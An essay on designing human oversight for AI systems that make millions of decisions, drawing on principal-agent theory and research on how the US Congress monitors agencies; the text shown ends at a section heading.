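# Designing human oversight for AI systems that make millions of decisions

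## Delegation, drift and the limits of checking

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Some laws now require it, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is partly a response to that article. If a system makes only a few decisions a day, a person can read each one and agree or disagree. This is harder with a system that makes millions of decisions a year, such as one that screens payments or decides claims for public benefits. Reading them all would take a large workforce, and an organisation that hired one would give up much of what it had gained by automating.

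Legislatures faced this problem long before AI. A parliament passes a law and leaves government agencies to carry it out, but it cannot follow every decision they make. Economists and political scientists have studied such arrangements for about half a century, and much of their vocabulary also applies to an organisation that hands decisions to software.

### Principals, agents and hidden action

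In *Abdication or Delegation?*, an essay on the US Congress and the bureaucracy, McCubbins defines the principal as the person who wants a task performed and the agent as the person who receives the authority to perform it. Delegation is handing over that authority. Principals delegate because the agent has expertise or can specialise in the work.

The roles can form a chain. A legislature that sets up a benefits agency is the principal and the agency is its agent. If the agency then uses an AI system to decide claims, the agency is the system's principal. "Agent" in this sense covers people, organisations and software, while "AI agent" is a narrower term for software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, however, that the standard American summary of the common law treats computer programs as instruments of the people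 who use them, and therefore not as agents. This matters for deciding who pays for harm, but it does not change how hard it is to check the program's work.

Delegation has a price. The principal pays for the agent's work and for the effort of supervising it, and also loses something whenever the agent chooses an option that is worse from the principal's point of view. According to McCubbins, such losses occur when three conditions hold together:

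- The agent can act without asking first, so the principal can only react.
- The interests of agent and principal conflict.
- The principal has no effective check on what the agent does.

An AI system that issues decisions without sign-off meets the first condition by design. Software may have no interests of its own to conflict with anyone's, but it can pursue a goal its designers specified badly, and the loss to the principal is much the same. Oversight is an attempt to remove the third condition.

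The usual obstacle is a lack of information. An employer knows less about a job candidate than the candidate does, and after hiring may still struggle to tell whether the work is any good. Arrow (1984) distinguished two forms of this gap in *The Economics of Agency*. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe, while hidden information is something that the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, when a caseworker refuses a disability claim, head office sees the refusal but not whether the caseworker read the medical file (hidden action) or what the caseworker learned about the claimant in an interview and left out of the notes (hidden information).

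Software can log every step it takes, but a log helps only if someone reads and understands it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that monitoring AI agents built on large language models requires designs that let the principal both observe and understand what the agent is doing. When a system makes millions of decisions, most of them stay hidden because nobody has read the logs.

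Complete monitoring is rare, according to Kolt, because it either costs too much or requires expertise that the principal lacked and hired the agent to supply. Partial monitoring can still be worth having. Holmstrom (1979) showed, in a mathematical model of a principal who pays an agent, that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can be used to make both of them better off. The result does not settle how much checking to buy, because checking costs money.

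### Drift

Delegated decisions drift when they persistently depart from what the principal wants. A wrong decision that isn't part of such a pattern is an isolated mistake.

Suppose the law lets people claiming help with rent prove what they pay with either a lease or a letter from the landlord. If an AI system misreads one smudged lease and denies the claim, reopening the case corrects this isolated mistake. Now suppose that after a software update the system stops accepting landlords' letters. Every claimant who has only a letter will be denied until somebody changes the system, and each denial will look like an ordinary refusal for missing evidence. Reversing one denial helps that claimant but leaves the cause in place. A single wrong denial looks much the same in both situations, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether it is the only one of its kind or one of thousands.

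Drift can occur without a bad motive. In government, it can come from officials who prefer a different policy from the one the legislature enacted, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. It can also occur when the agent has not changed, for example if the legislature amends the rule on landlords' letters and the system keeps applying the old one.

Machine-learning engineers use the word "drift" differently. "Data drift" means that the data coming into a model have changed from the data it was trained on, as when a recession brings many self-employed claimants to a system trained mostly on employees' files. Gaube and colleagues also mention "model drift", which can degrade a system's performance over time. Engineers can measure data drift without knowing what anyone wants from the decisions, whereas drift between a principal and an agent is a gap between the decisions and the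 principal's wishes. Data drift can cause such a gap, but a system may also cope well with new kinds of claimants. In the case of the landlords' letters, the incoming claims are the same as before, so a monitor that tracked only the incoming data would show nothing unusual.

### Ten million claims and twenty reviewers

An invented example shows how small a share of decisions people can check. An AI system decides 10 million benefit claims a year for a public agency, granting 7 million and denying 3 million. The agency employs 20 reviewers, who each spend 1,600 hours a year on cases. A reviewer needs 15 minutes to examine a case properly, which means reading the claim and the evidence and reaching an independent view.

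The reviewers therefore have 32,000 hours between them, and at four cases an hour they can examine 128,000 cases. This is the agency's review capacity, the number of decisions its reviewers can examine properly in a given time. It comes to 1.28% of all claims, or about one in 78.

| What the agency wants examined | Hours needed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 cases (1.28% of claims) | 32,000 | 20 |
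| All 3 million denials | 750,000 | about 470 |
| All 10 million claims | 2,500,000 | about 1,560 |

The exact figures matter less than their proportions. Doubling the staff would raise the share of claims examined to 2.56%. If a proper examination took only five minutes, the original 20 reviewers would still reach less than 4% of claims. If they divided their hours among all 10 million claims, they would have about 11.5 seconds for each, hardly enough to open the file, let alone find a reason to refuse approval.

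Hiring 1,560 reviewers is possible in principle. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that even where effective oversight of AI agents is feasible, its cost can undermine the reason for using them, which is that they work unsupervised. Real agencies may also have trouble using the reviewers they have. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants in AI-related jobs. They found that public bodies rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, whereas AI agents need continuous supervision.

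### Oversight and control

Oversight has no settled definition, even among scholars of legislatures. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), a study of the US Congress, says that scholars have largely overlooked what oversight is. In a well-known definition, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) describe it as "monitoring, rewarding, and punishing bureaucratic behavior". They distinguish it from administrative procedures, the rules for how an agency must make decisions.

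Writers on AI also differ in how they define oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to prevent future ones. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly to mean monitoring plus intervention, which includes a person overriding a single output before it does harm.

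The two schemes differ on how to classify review in which a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Manheim and Homewood class it as control, whereas for Gaube and colleagues it can be real-time oversight. Manheim and Homewood accept that the boundary between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the edge of the system. A factory line with an inspector at the end can count as an automated line that a person oversees, or as one larger system with a person inside it.

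A workable distinction is that direct control means making the decisions oneself or limiting in advance what the agent may decide, while oversight means watching someone else's decisions and then intervening. The benefits agency exercises control when it programs the system so that it cannot deny a claim from anyone over 80, and oversight when a reviewer reads denials and reverses the wrong ones. Having a reviewer approve each decision falls between the two, since the reviewer watches what the system proposes but can also stop it.

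Oversight requires both monitoring and intervention. Monitoring identifies problems but, as Kolt observes, does not by itself penalise or prevent them. Intervention, according to Gaube and colleagues, requires that the overseer understands enough to see when action is necessary and has the power to take it. A reviewer who spots a wrong denial is only monitoring if they can neither change it nor pass it on to someone who can.

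Oversight can do three things: detect errors, correct them and deter them. Detection comes first because people can't correct a failure they haven't noticed. Manheim and Homewood caution that a further review may catch a reviewer's slip, but more reviews of the same sort will not help if the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise a certain kind of failure.

People can correct a single decision or whatever produced it, and the difference is large in a system that makes millions of decisions. Suppose the fault with landlords' letters causes 30,000 wrong denials a year, or 0.3% of all claims. Reviewers who picked their 128,000 cases at random would see about 384 of them, which is plenty to reveal the fault if they recognise it. But if they only reverse those denials, over 29,600 claimants stay without their money. To help the rest, someone has to trace the cause, repair the system and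 reopen the earlier cases. Some corrections also come too late to undo the harm. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it catches it early enough, but a late housing payment may reach a tenant who has already lost the flat.

Deterrence works before any error occurs. McCubbins describes officials who keep within the limits Congress will accept because they know it could curtail their programmes or end their careers. Congress may then seldom need to act. For an AI system, the obvious people to deter are those who build and run it. Manheim and Homewood similarly list, as one benefit of reviewing failures, that it gives managers an incentive to reduce risks in advance.

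The agency in the example can put its reviewers' attention to four uses:

- Approval of each decision means that a person must agree before the system's decision takes effect.
- In a sampling audit, reviewers closely examine a selected share of decisions and use the results to estimate how many of all the decisions are wrong.
- Complaint-triggered review is the examination of a decision because someone, usually the claimant, has objected to it.
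- Adversarial challenge is a search for wrong decisions or weaknesses in the system by someone who has a duty to find them or earns a reward for doing so.

Sampling audits and complaint-triggered review closely resemble two forms of political oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called police patrols and fire alarms. In the benefits agency, all four uses draw on the same 32,000 hours of reviewer time, so more time for one leaves less for the others.

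## How legislatures watch agencies

McCubbins and Schwartz introduced the terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" in reply to a common complaint that the US Congress gives power to agencies and then takes little interest in how they use it. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, summarise the usual evidence for this: oversight hearings were rare, Congress gave agencies' budgets and appointments only perfunctory attention, and its members often knew little about agencies' work. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1984 article, lists three explanations offered at the time: policy had become too complex for legislators to follow, they wanted to keep administration out of politics, or Congress was too decentralised to give any oversight body real power.

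All three explanations assume that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz argued instead that Congress preferred a kind of oversight its critics had not counted.

### Why legislators prefer fire alarms

Their argument has three assumptions, which Magazinnik (2020) sets out in lecture slides for the course *Introduction to the American Political Process*:

- Congress can oversee agencies in two ways. In a police patrol it looks for violations itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations or holding hearings. In a fire-alarm system it equips citizens and interest groups to do the looking, by giving them access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court and help in acting together.
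- Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they try to claim credit and avoid blame.
- Agencies act as agents of Congress.

Legislators will therefore prefer fire alarms. Suppose a senator's staff spend a month reading a benefits agency's files. Most of the decisions will be in order, and some of the faulty ones will affect people who haven't noticed the error and wouldn't credit the senator for fixing it. If the staff instead answer letters from people whose claims the agency refused, every case involves someone who already cares about it. The letter-writers have also used their own time and money to find these cases.

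Fire alarms have another advantage when laws are vague, according to Wikisum. If a law tells an agency to charge "reasonable" fees, staff who read the files cannot easily tell whether a $200 fee breaks it. Complaints at least show which fees constituents consider unreasonable.

McCubbins and Schwartz also conclude that Congress will not neglect oversight, because fire alarms bring legislators political benefits with almost no effort. This conclusion rests on legislators' interests and doesn't establish how many violations come to light. A senator loses no votes over an unlawful refusal that nobody complains about, however much harm it does. An organisation that wants all its decisions to be right would also care about that refusal, so it needs another reason to rely on alarms.

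Patrols are also more common than the critics of Congress had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies, and *Keeping tabs on the executive* found that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Committees often hold hearings in response to complaints, so these findings do not refute the fire-alarm theory, and a count of hearings cannot show how much of the work is patrolling.

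### Moe's objection

The political scientist Terry Moe attacked what he called the theory of "congressional dominance," which assumes that agencies act as agents of Congress. He charged that its proponents asserted legislative control without showing it. The charge has force, since a theory that assumes agencies serve Congress cannot also count their obedience as a finding. To show control, a researcher would have to trace how a complaint reaches a legislator, what the legislator does about it and whether the agency then changes course. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew much about the institutions of control but far less about why individual legislators decide to intervene after an agency has acted.

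Agencies can also use procedures for their own ends. Magazinnik cites Rachel Potter's book *Bending the Rules*, which describes how agencies respond to the processes legislators set up, often with the advantage of moving first. The Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law of 2010, runs to more than 2,400 pages but does not specify whether women must pay for contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule making it free to patients as a preventive service. Legislators who disagreed then had to undo a policy already in place.

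Defenders of the theory reply that control is a working assumption, like the economist's assumption that firms maximise profits, and should be tested by its predictions. They also say punishment is rare because the threat of it deters agencies. A commentary published by the American Institute for Economic Research compares Congress's power over agencies to nuclear weapons, which no state has used in combat since 1945 but which still constrain how states behave.

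That would explain why Congress rarely punishes agencies it controls effectively. But Congress would not punish an agency it had forgotten either, so the absence of punishment does not show whether Congress is in control. Cases where Congress does act are better evidence, and *Congress in the Administrative State* reports that congressional oversight has a significant effect on agencies.

### When to believe an interested party

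A fire alarm helps a legislator only if the legislator can believe it, and people who raise alarms usually want something. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when a legislator can learn from such people. It starts from Max Weber's argument that officials gain power over legislatures by keeping their knowledge secret. A legislator can try to uncover that knowledge in three ways: by investigating directly, which is expensive; by asking the agency, which may not want to share it; or by listening to an outside group, which reports for free but may mislead.

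In their model, an agency has proposed to replace an existing policy, and the legislator does not know what the proposal would do. Events then run as follows:

1. An informed group tells the legislator that the proposal is either better or worse than the existing policy, judged by what the legislator wants. The group may lie.
2. With some probability, a third party called the verifier reveals the truth. A group that has lied then pays a penalty.
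3. The legislator may pay to investigate directly.
4. The legislator accepts the proposal or keeps the existing policy.

The group's expected penalty for lying is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of exposure. If the group says the proposal is better than the existing policy, it may still be lying, because a large enough gain would outweigh the expected penalty. But the legislator can rule out the possibility that the proposal is only slightly worse, since the group would then gain too little from a lie to risk it.

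Legislators can also learn from how much money or effort an action takes. If an agency has to spend heavily to make a proposal, the legislator can infer that it expects a substantial change in return. Similarly, a claimant who spends a day preparing an appeal shows that the refusal matters enough to them to justify a day's work, but not that the refusal was wrong. These burdens have to be judged against people's means, because a fee that a company hardly notices may stop a poor claimant from complaining.

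The other two conditions are shared aims and verification. A group that wants what the legislator wants has little reason to mislead. A verifier sometimes reveals the truth and also makes lies less likely to succeed. Apart from a few extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, but if none of them holds, the legislator learns nothing from the group. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that if direct investigation is also too expensive, delegation amounts to abdication. The legislator can still reward and punish but does not know when to do so.

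### A worked example

Lupia and McCubbins give a numerical example, retold here with an invented setting and some of the arithmetic redone. Policies lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean stricter limits on factory smoke. The current limit is at 0.2, and the legislator wants 0.5. The agency wants 0.1 and proposes it. The legislator cannot tell from the technical text what the proposal would do, and considers every point on the scale equally likely. The legislator's loss is the distance between the final policy and 0.5.

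Keeping the current limit means a loss of 0.3. Accepting an unknown proposal means an average loss of 0.25, so the legislator accepts. The actual loss is 0.4. A direct investigation would have prevented this mistake, but the legislator has to decide whether to investigate before knowing the loss. A legislator who always investigated and accepted only proposals between 0.2 and 0.8 would have an average loss of 0.21. Investigation is therefore worthwhile only if the resources it uses are equivalent to a loss of less than 0.04.

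Now a group that calls itself a residents' association offers its opinion. The legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that the group wants 0.5 and a 20% chance that it speaks for factory owners who want 0.1. The group actually speaks for the factory owners, and it says the proposal is better than the current limit. Because the legislator thinks the group probably wants 0.5, the expected loss from accepting falls to about 0.17. The legislator accepts with more confidence than before and again loses 0.4.

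Finally, suppose the group faces a one-in-four chance of exposure and a penalty of 0.4, for an expected penalty of 0.1. Moving the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 is worth only 0.1 to the factory owners, so lying no longer brings a net gain. The group reports "worse" and the legislator keeps the current limit.

| Arrangement | Legislator's decision | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Accepts | 0.4 |
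| Group reports, no penalty for lying | Accepts | 0.4 |
| Group reports, expected penalty of 0.1 | Rejects | 0.3 |
| No report, proposing costs the agency 0.05 | Accepts | 0.4 |
| No report, proposing costs the agency 0.1 | No proposal to decide on | 0.3 |

In the last two rows, the legislator imposes a cost on making a proposal. At a cost of 0.05, the agency still proposes its change. The legislator can infer that the proposal would move the limit by more than 0.05, but not in which direction, and still accepts it. At 0.1, the agency makes no proposal. But a cost that high would also deter an agency that wanted to make a small improvement, and Lupia and McCubbins point out that raising the cost far enough is equivalent to not delegating.

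### Rivals, auditors and one-sided alarms

Penalties for lying need not be large or certain, but someone has to catch the liars, which Lupia and McCubbins expect to be the hardest part. They suggest having rival groups check each other. Thousands of groups compete for legislators' time, and a group that gives a legislator false information may not be heard again. Congress also has its own auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which examines agencies' books and investigates their performance when members ask. Its ability to investigate helps make the alarms credible.

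Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, thinks legislators usually know what an interest group wants. On air quality, Congress has a better idea of what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants than of what current policy achieves. Such groups also tend to want more extreme policies than Congress or the agency. If Bawn is right, legislators can seldom rely on sharing a group's aims and depend more on penalties and on the group's rivals.

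Rivals are useful to a legislature only if both sides can speak up. Bawn interprets the groups' different costs in the model as the difference between organised and unorganised interests. An organised interest, such as an industry, has the expertise to understand a proposal and a reputation to protect. Unorganised interests, such as consumers, must put in effort to learn what the proposal means for them. A legislature that hears mostly from the organised side may get accurate reports but learn only about the violations that hurt that side.

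*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews two further problems. The economist Canice Prendergast showed how alarms can be one-sided. Students complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not too high, and an agency's clients complain when it denies them benefits but not when it grants them by mistake. An official who wants to avoid complaints can therefore grant doubtful claims. The other problem is crying wolf. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec studied US appeals courts, where a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court to a decision it would want to reverse. A judge with extreme views may dissent over departures from the Court's views that are too small to be worth its effort, until the Court stops paying attention.

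Cameron and Gordon analyze elections, in which challengers raise alarms about the people in office. They find that these alarms can inform voters very well, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician can dismiss them as fake.

### Procedures that make alarms possible

Even a believable alarm is of limited use if legislators cannot agree on how to respond. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), in which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast extend their 1987 argument, explains why agreement may be impossible.

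Their reasoning can be simplified to policies on a single scale. Suppose the House of Representatives wants a policy at 4, the Senate at 5 and the President at 7, and they replace an old policy at 0 with a law at 5. Each can block a new law. (McCubbins and colleagues leave out Congress's power to override a veto.) If the agency carries out the law at 6, the House and Senate would like to return to 5, but the President prefers 6 and vetoes the correction. The agency is safe from correction anywhere between 4 and 7, because any change would make at least one of the three worse off.

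If the agency goes further and sets the policy at 3, all three want to change it. They probably still will not return to 5, because the House is no happier with 5 than with 3 and will hold out for something closer to 4. So the original bargain is lost even though everyone knows what the agency did and nobody's preferences have changed.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that legislators should constrain an agency before it acts. The simplest constraint is a law that states exactly what the agency must do, but legislators often cannot write one, because the best policy depends on technical knowledge that they lack or that keeps changing. They can instead set the procedure the agency must follow when it makes decisions. Under formal rulemaking, the most demanding US procedure, an agency must announce that it is considering a change and invite comments. Often it must then publish a provisional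 rule and invite comments again. It must also hold a hearing at which interested people can testify and cross-examine witnesses. It must record the evidence for its decision and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

Such requirements equip people to raise an alarm later:

- Notice tells them that a decision is coming while they can still influence it.
- Records and reasons give them something specific to dispute and give a court something to check.
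- Standing, the right to bring a case, gives them somewhere to take the dispute.
- Delay gives legislators time to respond before the new policy takes effect and gathers supporters.

Procedures also affect who must produce evidence. In the United States, a company must prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas the regulator had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. When the evidence is unclear, the drug rule favours patients, while the chemical rule favoured manufacturers. McCubbins and colleagues use the term "stacking the deck" for legislators choosing procedures that favour the groups they meant a law to help. If the procedures work, the agency will respond to those groups without further instructions, even as the groups' wishes change.

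McCubbins and colleagues' main case is air pollution. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, and the courts then read into it a duty to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. Many legislators had not foreseen this, they say, and Congress was too divided to undo it in substance. In 1977 Congress instead changed how the Environmental Protection Agency made rules, and required it to keep a fuller written record and to state its intentions and the basis for its decisions more clearly.

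Legislators may choose a procedure to help a group and still fail. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tests the deck-stacking argument on a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, paid physicians. When the agency in charge invited comments on the new payment system, it responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was meant to benefit. Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but the comment procedure did not favour the intended group.

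Moe instead attributed the structure of agencies to interest-group politics, arguing in a 1989 essay, summarised in Wikisum's *Moe*, that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". On this view, the groups that lost the fight over a law may have demanded a cumbersome procedure to slow the agency down, so it is unsafe to assume that the procedure exists to help the legislature control the agency.

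### What silence means

If nobody complains, the agency may be complying, or the people it has harmed may be unable to raise an alarm. They may not know what happened, may lack the money or time to object, or may have no right to be heard. In Allen v. Wright (1984), parents of Black schoolchildren tried to challenge federal tax exemptions for racially discriminatory private schools. The US Supreme Court held that they had no standing to sue because the schools had not denied equal treatment to their own children.

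Silence should reassure a legislator more when people would be likely to raise an alarm if something were wrong. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that an agency is departing from the law, and nobody raises false alarms. If affected people would report a departure nine times out of ten, silence lowers that chance to about 4%. If they would report it one time in ten, silence lowers it only to about 28%.

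Clinton and Tessin (2008) looked for alarms outside agency oversight, in a setting where voters are the principals and members of Congress are the agents. If the theory held there, strong challengers should be more likely to run against members who voted against their constituents' wishes, and campaign advertisements should publicise those votes. They found no evidence of either. Their study shows that a group with an apparent motive to raise an alarm may not do so.

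Legislators can make an absence of complaints more informative by widening the right to sue, as several environmental laws have done, or by paying for people to take part. Lupia and McCubbins mention federal agencies that set up offices to help consumers challenge agency proposals in court. These measures make it more likely that a violation produces a complaint, but people who never learn of a decision cannot use them.

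McCubbins and colleagues expect that if a favoured group withers away and stops using its procedural rights, policy will move away from what the group wanted. They expect legislators not to mind, because nobody whose support they need is complaining. A benefits agency that owes every claimant a correct decision has a different aim, so if one group stopped complaining, the agency would have a reason to look more closely. Its reviewers could carry out a police patrol by examining a selection of that group's cases themselves.

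## What legislative oversight changes

Most research on congressional oversight measures what Congress does, such as how many hearings its committees hold, rather than whether agencies then behave differently. The few studies that measure results suggest that hearings change agencies' behavior modestly. At an oversight hearing, committee members question officials in public. The committee cannot punish an agency by itself, because only Congress as a whole can cut a budget or change a law. A hearing therefore works through publicity and the possibility that Congress will act later.

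### From an alarm to a response

An alarm achieves nothing unless a legislator acts on it. To challenge an agency's proposal credibly, a legislator has to understand the subject, which takes work that voters will seldom notice. Hall and Miler argue in *What Happens After the Alarm?* that interest groups do some of this work for legislators who already agree with them. Lobbyists supply data, explain research and draft questions for hearings. One lobbyist told Hall and Miler about "panic calls" from legislators' staff who needed questions just before a hearing.

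Hall and Miler tested the argument on the Environmental Protection Agency's late 1996 proposal to tighten the limits on smog and soot. Industry groups warned about costs and jobs, while health and environmental groups defended the proposal. Hall and Miler asked 15 leading lobbyists how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted the arguments each member made for or against the proposal in five hearings and in letters to the agency.

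Both sides mainly lobbied their allies. Industry lobbyists had more than three times as many contacts with firm allies as with uncommitted members, and almost six times as many as with opponents. Members whose allies contacted them more often were also more active. After allowing for members' views, districts and committee posts, Hall and Miler estimated that a typical supporter of stricter limits would make about one argument with no contact from the health and environmental side, and almost four after 30 contacts. An industry ally would make about 2.5 arguments with no contact from industry, four after 30 contacts and more than 12 after 80.

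Industry had about twice as many contacts as its opponents overall, but its campaign contributions made no detectable difference to how active members were. In this dispute, a wealthy group's advantage came from the lobbyists it could send, so a poorer group with an equally good complaint could expect less help from Congress.

This was a single, unusually prominent dispute. Lobbyists may also have sought out members who were going to be active anyway, although Hall and Miler's statistical checks showed no sign of this. Active legislators also do not always change what an agency does. For example, President Clinton approved the revised standards in June 1997, despite industry's advantage on the committee.

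### When committees hold hearings

Party politics also affects how much oversight Congress does. Earlier researchers found that committees hold more hearings under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. But MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, examined hearings from 1946 to 2010 and found that committees hold just as many in the first session after one party gains control of both Congress and the presidency.

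MacDonald and McGrath's explanation is that committees use the opportunity to undo what agencies did under the previous president. In 1993, for example, after 12 years of Republican administrations, Democrats in Congress could work with agency heads appointed by a Democratic president. Data for 1999 to 2011 fit this explanation, because committees in such periods concentrated on agencies whose political views were close to their own. If hearings served only to embarrass a rival president, committees would have little reason to hold so many at these times. However, MacDonald and McGrath counted hearings and did not measure whether agencies changed what they did.

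Committees also have a reason to leave some problems alone. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, the legal scholar Brian Feinstein points out that a committee that disagrees with the rest of Congress takes a risk when it draws attention to a problem, because Congress might respond with a law that the committee likes even less than the agency's conduct. Consistent with this, Feinstein found that hearings were more likely when a committee's views were close to its chamber's. A lack of hearings, like a lack of complaints, is therefore weak evidence that an agency is doing well.

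### Whether a problem recurs

A case Feinstein describes shows why it is hard to tell whether a hearing worked. In 2000, after more than a hundred deaths linked to failed Firestone tyres, Congress gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration until mid-2002 to set up a system for reporting defects. In January 2002 the inspector general, who audits the agency's parent department from within, criticised the agency's slow progress. Legislators repeated the criticism at a hearing the following month, and the agency completed the first phase of the system nine months later.

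This looks like a success for oversight, but hearings are not always necessary or sufficient to fix a problem. The inspector general had also criticised the agency for inconsistent decisions about recalls, and it dealt with that problem without any pressure from legislators. At the same hearing, legislators complained about a late rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The agency issued the rule, but a court struck it down, and the work was still unfinished in September 2004.

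Feinstein therefore compared 14,431 "infractions", which are criticisms of federal agencies published between 1991 and 2012. About 83% came from inspectors general and the rest from the Government Accountability Office's lists of management challenges and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein classified each infraction by agency and by one of 42 subjects, such as procurement or leniency towards regulated companies. An infraction counted as having had a hearing if a committee held one on the same agency and subject within 12 months. It counted as recurring if one of the four sources criticised the same agency on the same subject during the 12 months after that.

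For each of the 5,202 infractions with a hearing, a matching procedure selected a comparison infraction without one, on the same subject and from the same two-year Congress. It also looked for the closest match on nine other characteristics, including the number of critical editorials, whether the agency was mainly a regulator, and how far apart the political views of the agency, committee and Congress were. The analysis left out 4,237 infractions that the procedure did not select.

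Infractions recurred in 33.3% of cases with a hearing and 40.9% of cases without one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Feinstein's headline figure, that a hearing made recurrence 18.5% less likely, is this difference as a share of the 40.9%.

If Congress held hearings on 100 such problems, about 59 would have gone away anyway, 33 would recur despite the hearings, and the hearings would prevent the other seven or eight from recurring. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 recurrences a year, but the two rates imply about 18, which is 7.6% of the roughly 236 infractions a year that had a hearing.

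The estimated effect did not clearly differ between unified and divided government. It was slightly smaller for the most politically charged infractions, at 14.6%, and the margin of error for that estimate included zero.

Matching can adjust only for characteristics the researcher measured. Hearings will look more effective than they are if committees tend to pick problems that agencies can fix easily, and less effective if they tend to pick harder ones. The measure of recurrence is also indirect. A problem disappears from the data when inspectors and editorial writers stop mentioning it, whether or not the agency has solved it, and two unrelated procurement failures at one agency count as a recurrence.

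### Improper payments

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, an outcome that is closer to an error rate. These are payments that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. They include fraud and payments that lacked the required documents, and they totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. They suit a study of oversight because legislators of both parties want fewer of them, so an agency cannot excuse a high rate by pointing to conflicting instructions.

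Fire alarms also rarely reveal payment errors. Ban and Hill examined 34,419 contacts between individual legislators and 11 agencies in fiscal years 2005 to 2014, and only 80 concerned payment problems. Legislators mostly write to agencies about matters that affect their constituents, and constituents rarely complain about being overpaid. Congress knows the size of the problem mainly because a 2002 law required agencies to audit samples of their own payments.

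Ban and Hill combined the resulting estimates with records of hearings for fiscal years 2000 to 2021. Their main model explains the improper payment rate of each agency in each year as a sum:

*rate = agency's usual level + general level that year + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since last hearing) + unexplained remainder*

The first term removes lasting differences between agencies. The Treasury's rate, for instance, exceeded 20%, largely because tax officials struggle to verify claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The second term removes anything that affected all agencies in a given year, such as a new law. β measures how much the rate changes in the year of the hearing, and γ measures how much it changes with each year afterwards. Ban and Hill expected the benefit to build gradually, because agencies need time to retrain staff and replace their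 systems.

The rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year after a hearing for whole agencies, and by about 0.17 points for the individual programmes they run. Ban and Hill consider this small and illustrate it with the federal highway construction programme, which made $697 million of improper payments in 2021. A reduction of 0.2 points, the programme estimate after rounding, would cut that by about $99 million, to $598 million.

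In the year of the hearing itself, the estimated rate was about 0.6 points *higher*, although this figure is very uncertain. A more flexible version of the model also showed higher rates in the hearing year and the year after, followed by declines. Ban and Hill think that agencies were finding more errors, not making more. An agency examines its 2010 payments in 2011, so a hearing held in 2010 can make staff search those payments more thoroughly. The Department of Health and Human Services told Congress in 2016 that improper payments can also rise when a programme tightens its requirements, until everyone has adapted to the new rules. In either case, an overseer who judged a hearing by the next set of figures could wrongly conclude that it had done harm.

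The later decline is less certain than the main estimates suggest, because its size depends on how Ban and Hill model it:

| Method | Estimated change in the rate after a hearing |
|---|---|
| Gradual change, agencies | Down about 0.1 points each year |
| Gradual change, programmes | Down about 0.17 points each year |
| One lasting step | Down about 1.5 points on average |
| Estimator that leaves out agencies with earlier hearings as comparisons | No substantial effect, with a wide margin of error |

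A lasting drop of 1.5 points would be fairly large, about a quarter of the mean rate in 2021. The last row uses an alternative estimator to address a known weakness of the main method. Agencies had their hearings at different times, so the main method partly compares agencies that have just had a hearing with agencies that had one earlier. If the earlier group is still improving, it is a poor guide to what would have happened without a hearing. The alternative estimator removes these comparisons but has less information to use. Its result weakens the case that hearings reduce improper payments, but it is too imprecise to show that they have no effect.

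Committees do not choose agencies for hearings at random. Ban and Hill checked whether committees picked agencies whose rates had recently been rising or falling, and found no such pattern. That makes it less likely that the estimates merely reflect an existing trend.

The mean rate of improper payments among programmes that had to audit their payments rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, although Congress passed several laws on the subject and held 80 hearings between fiscal years 2003 and 2021. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which programmes were reporting. The longest improvement followed a presidential order and a new law in fiscal year 2010. The mean fell from around 5% in 2009 to about 3.75% in 2013, but later rose again.

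The estimates compare an agency's rate with what it would have been without a hearing, so hearings can help even when the average rate rises. For example, if a rate would have risen from 5% to 6% and a hearing kept it to 5.5%, the hearing lowered it by half a percentage point.

### A solved problem and a high error rate

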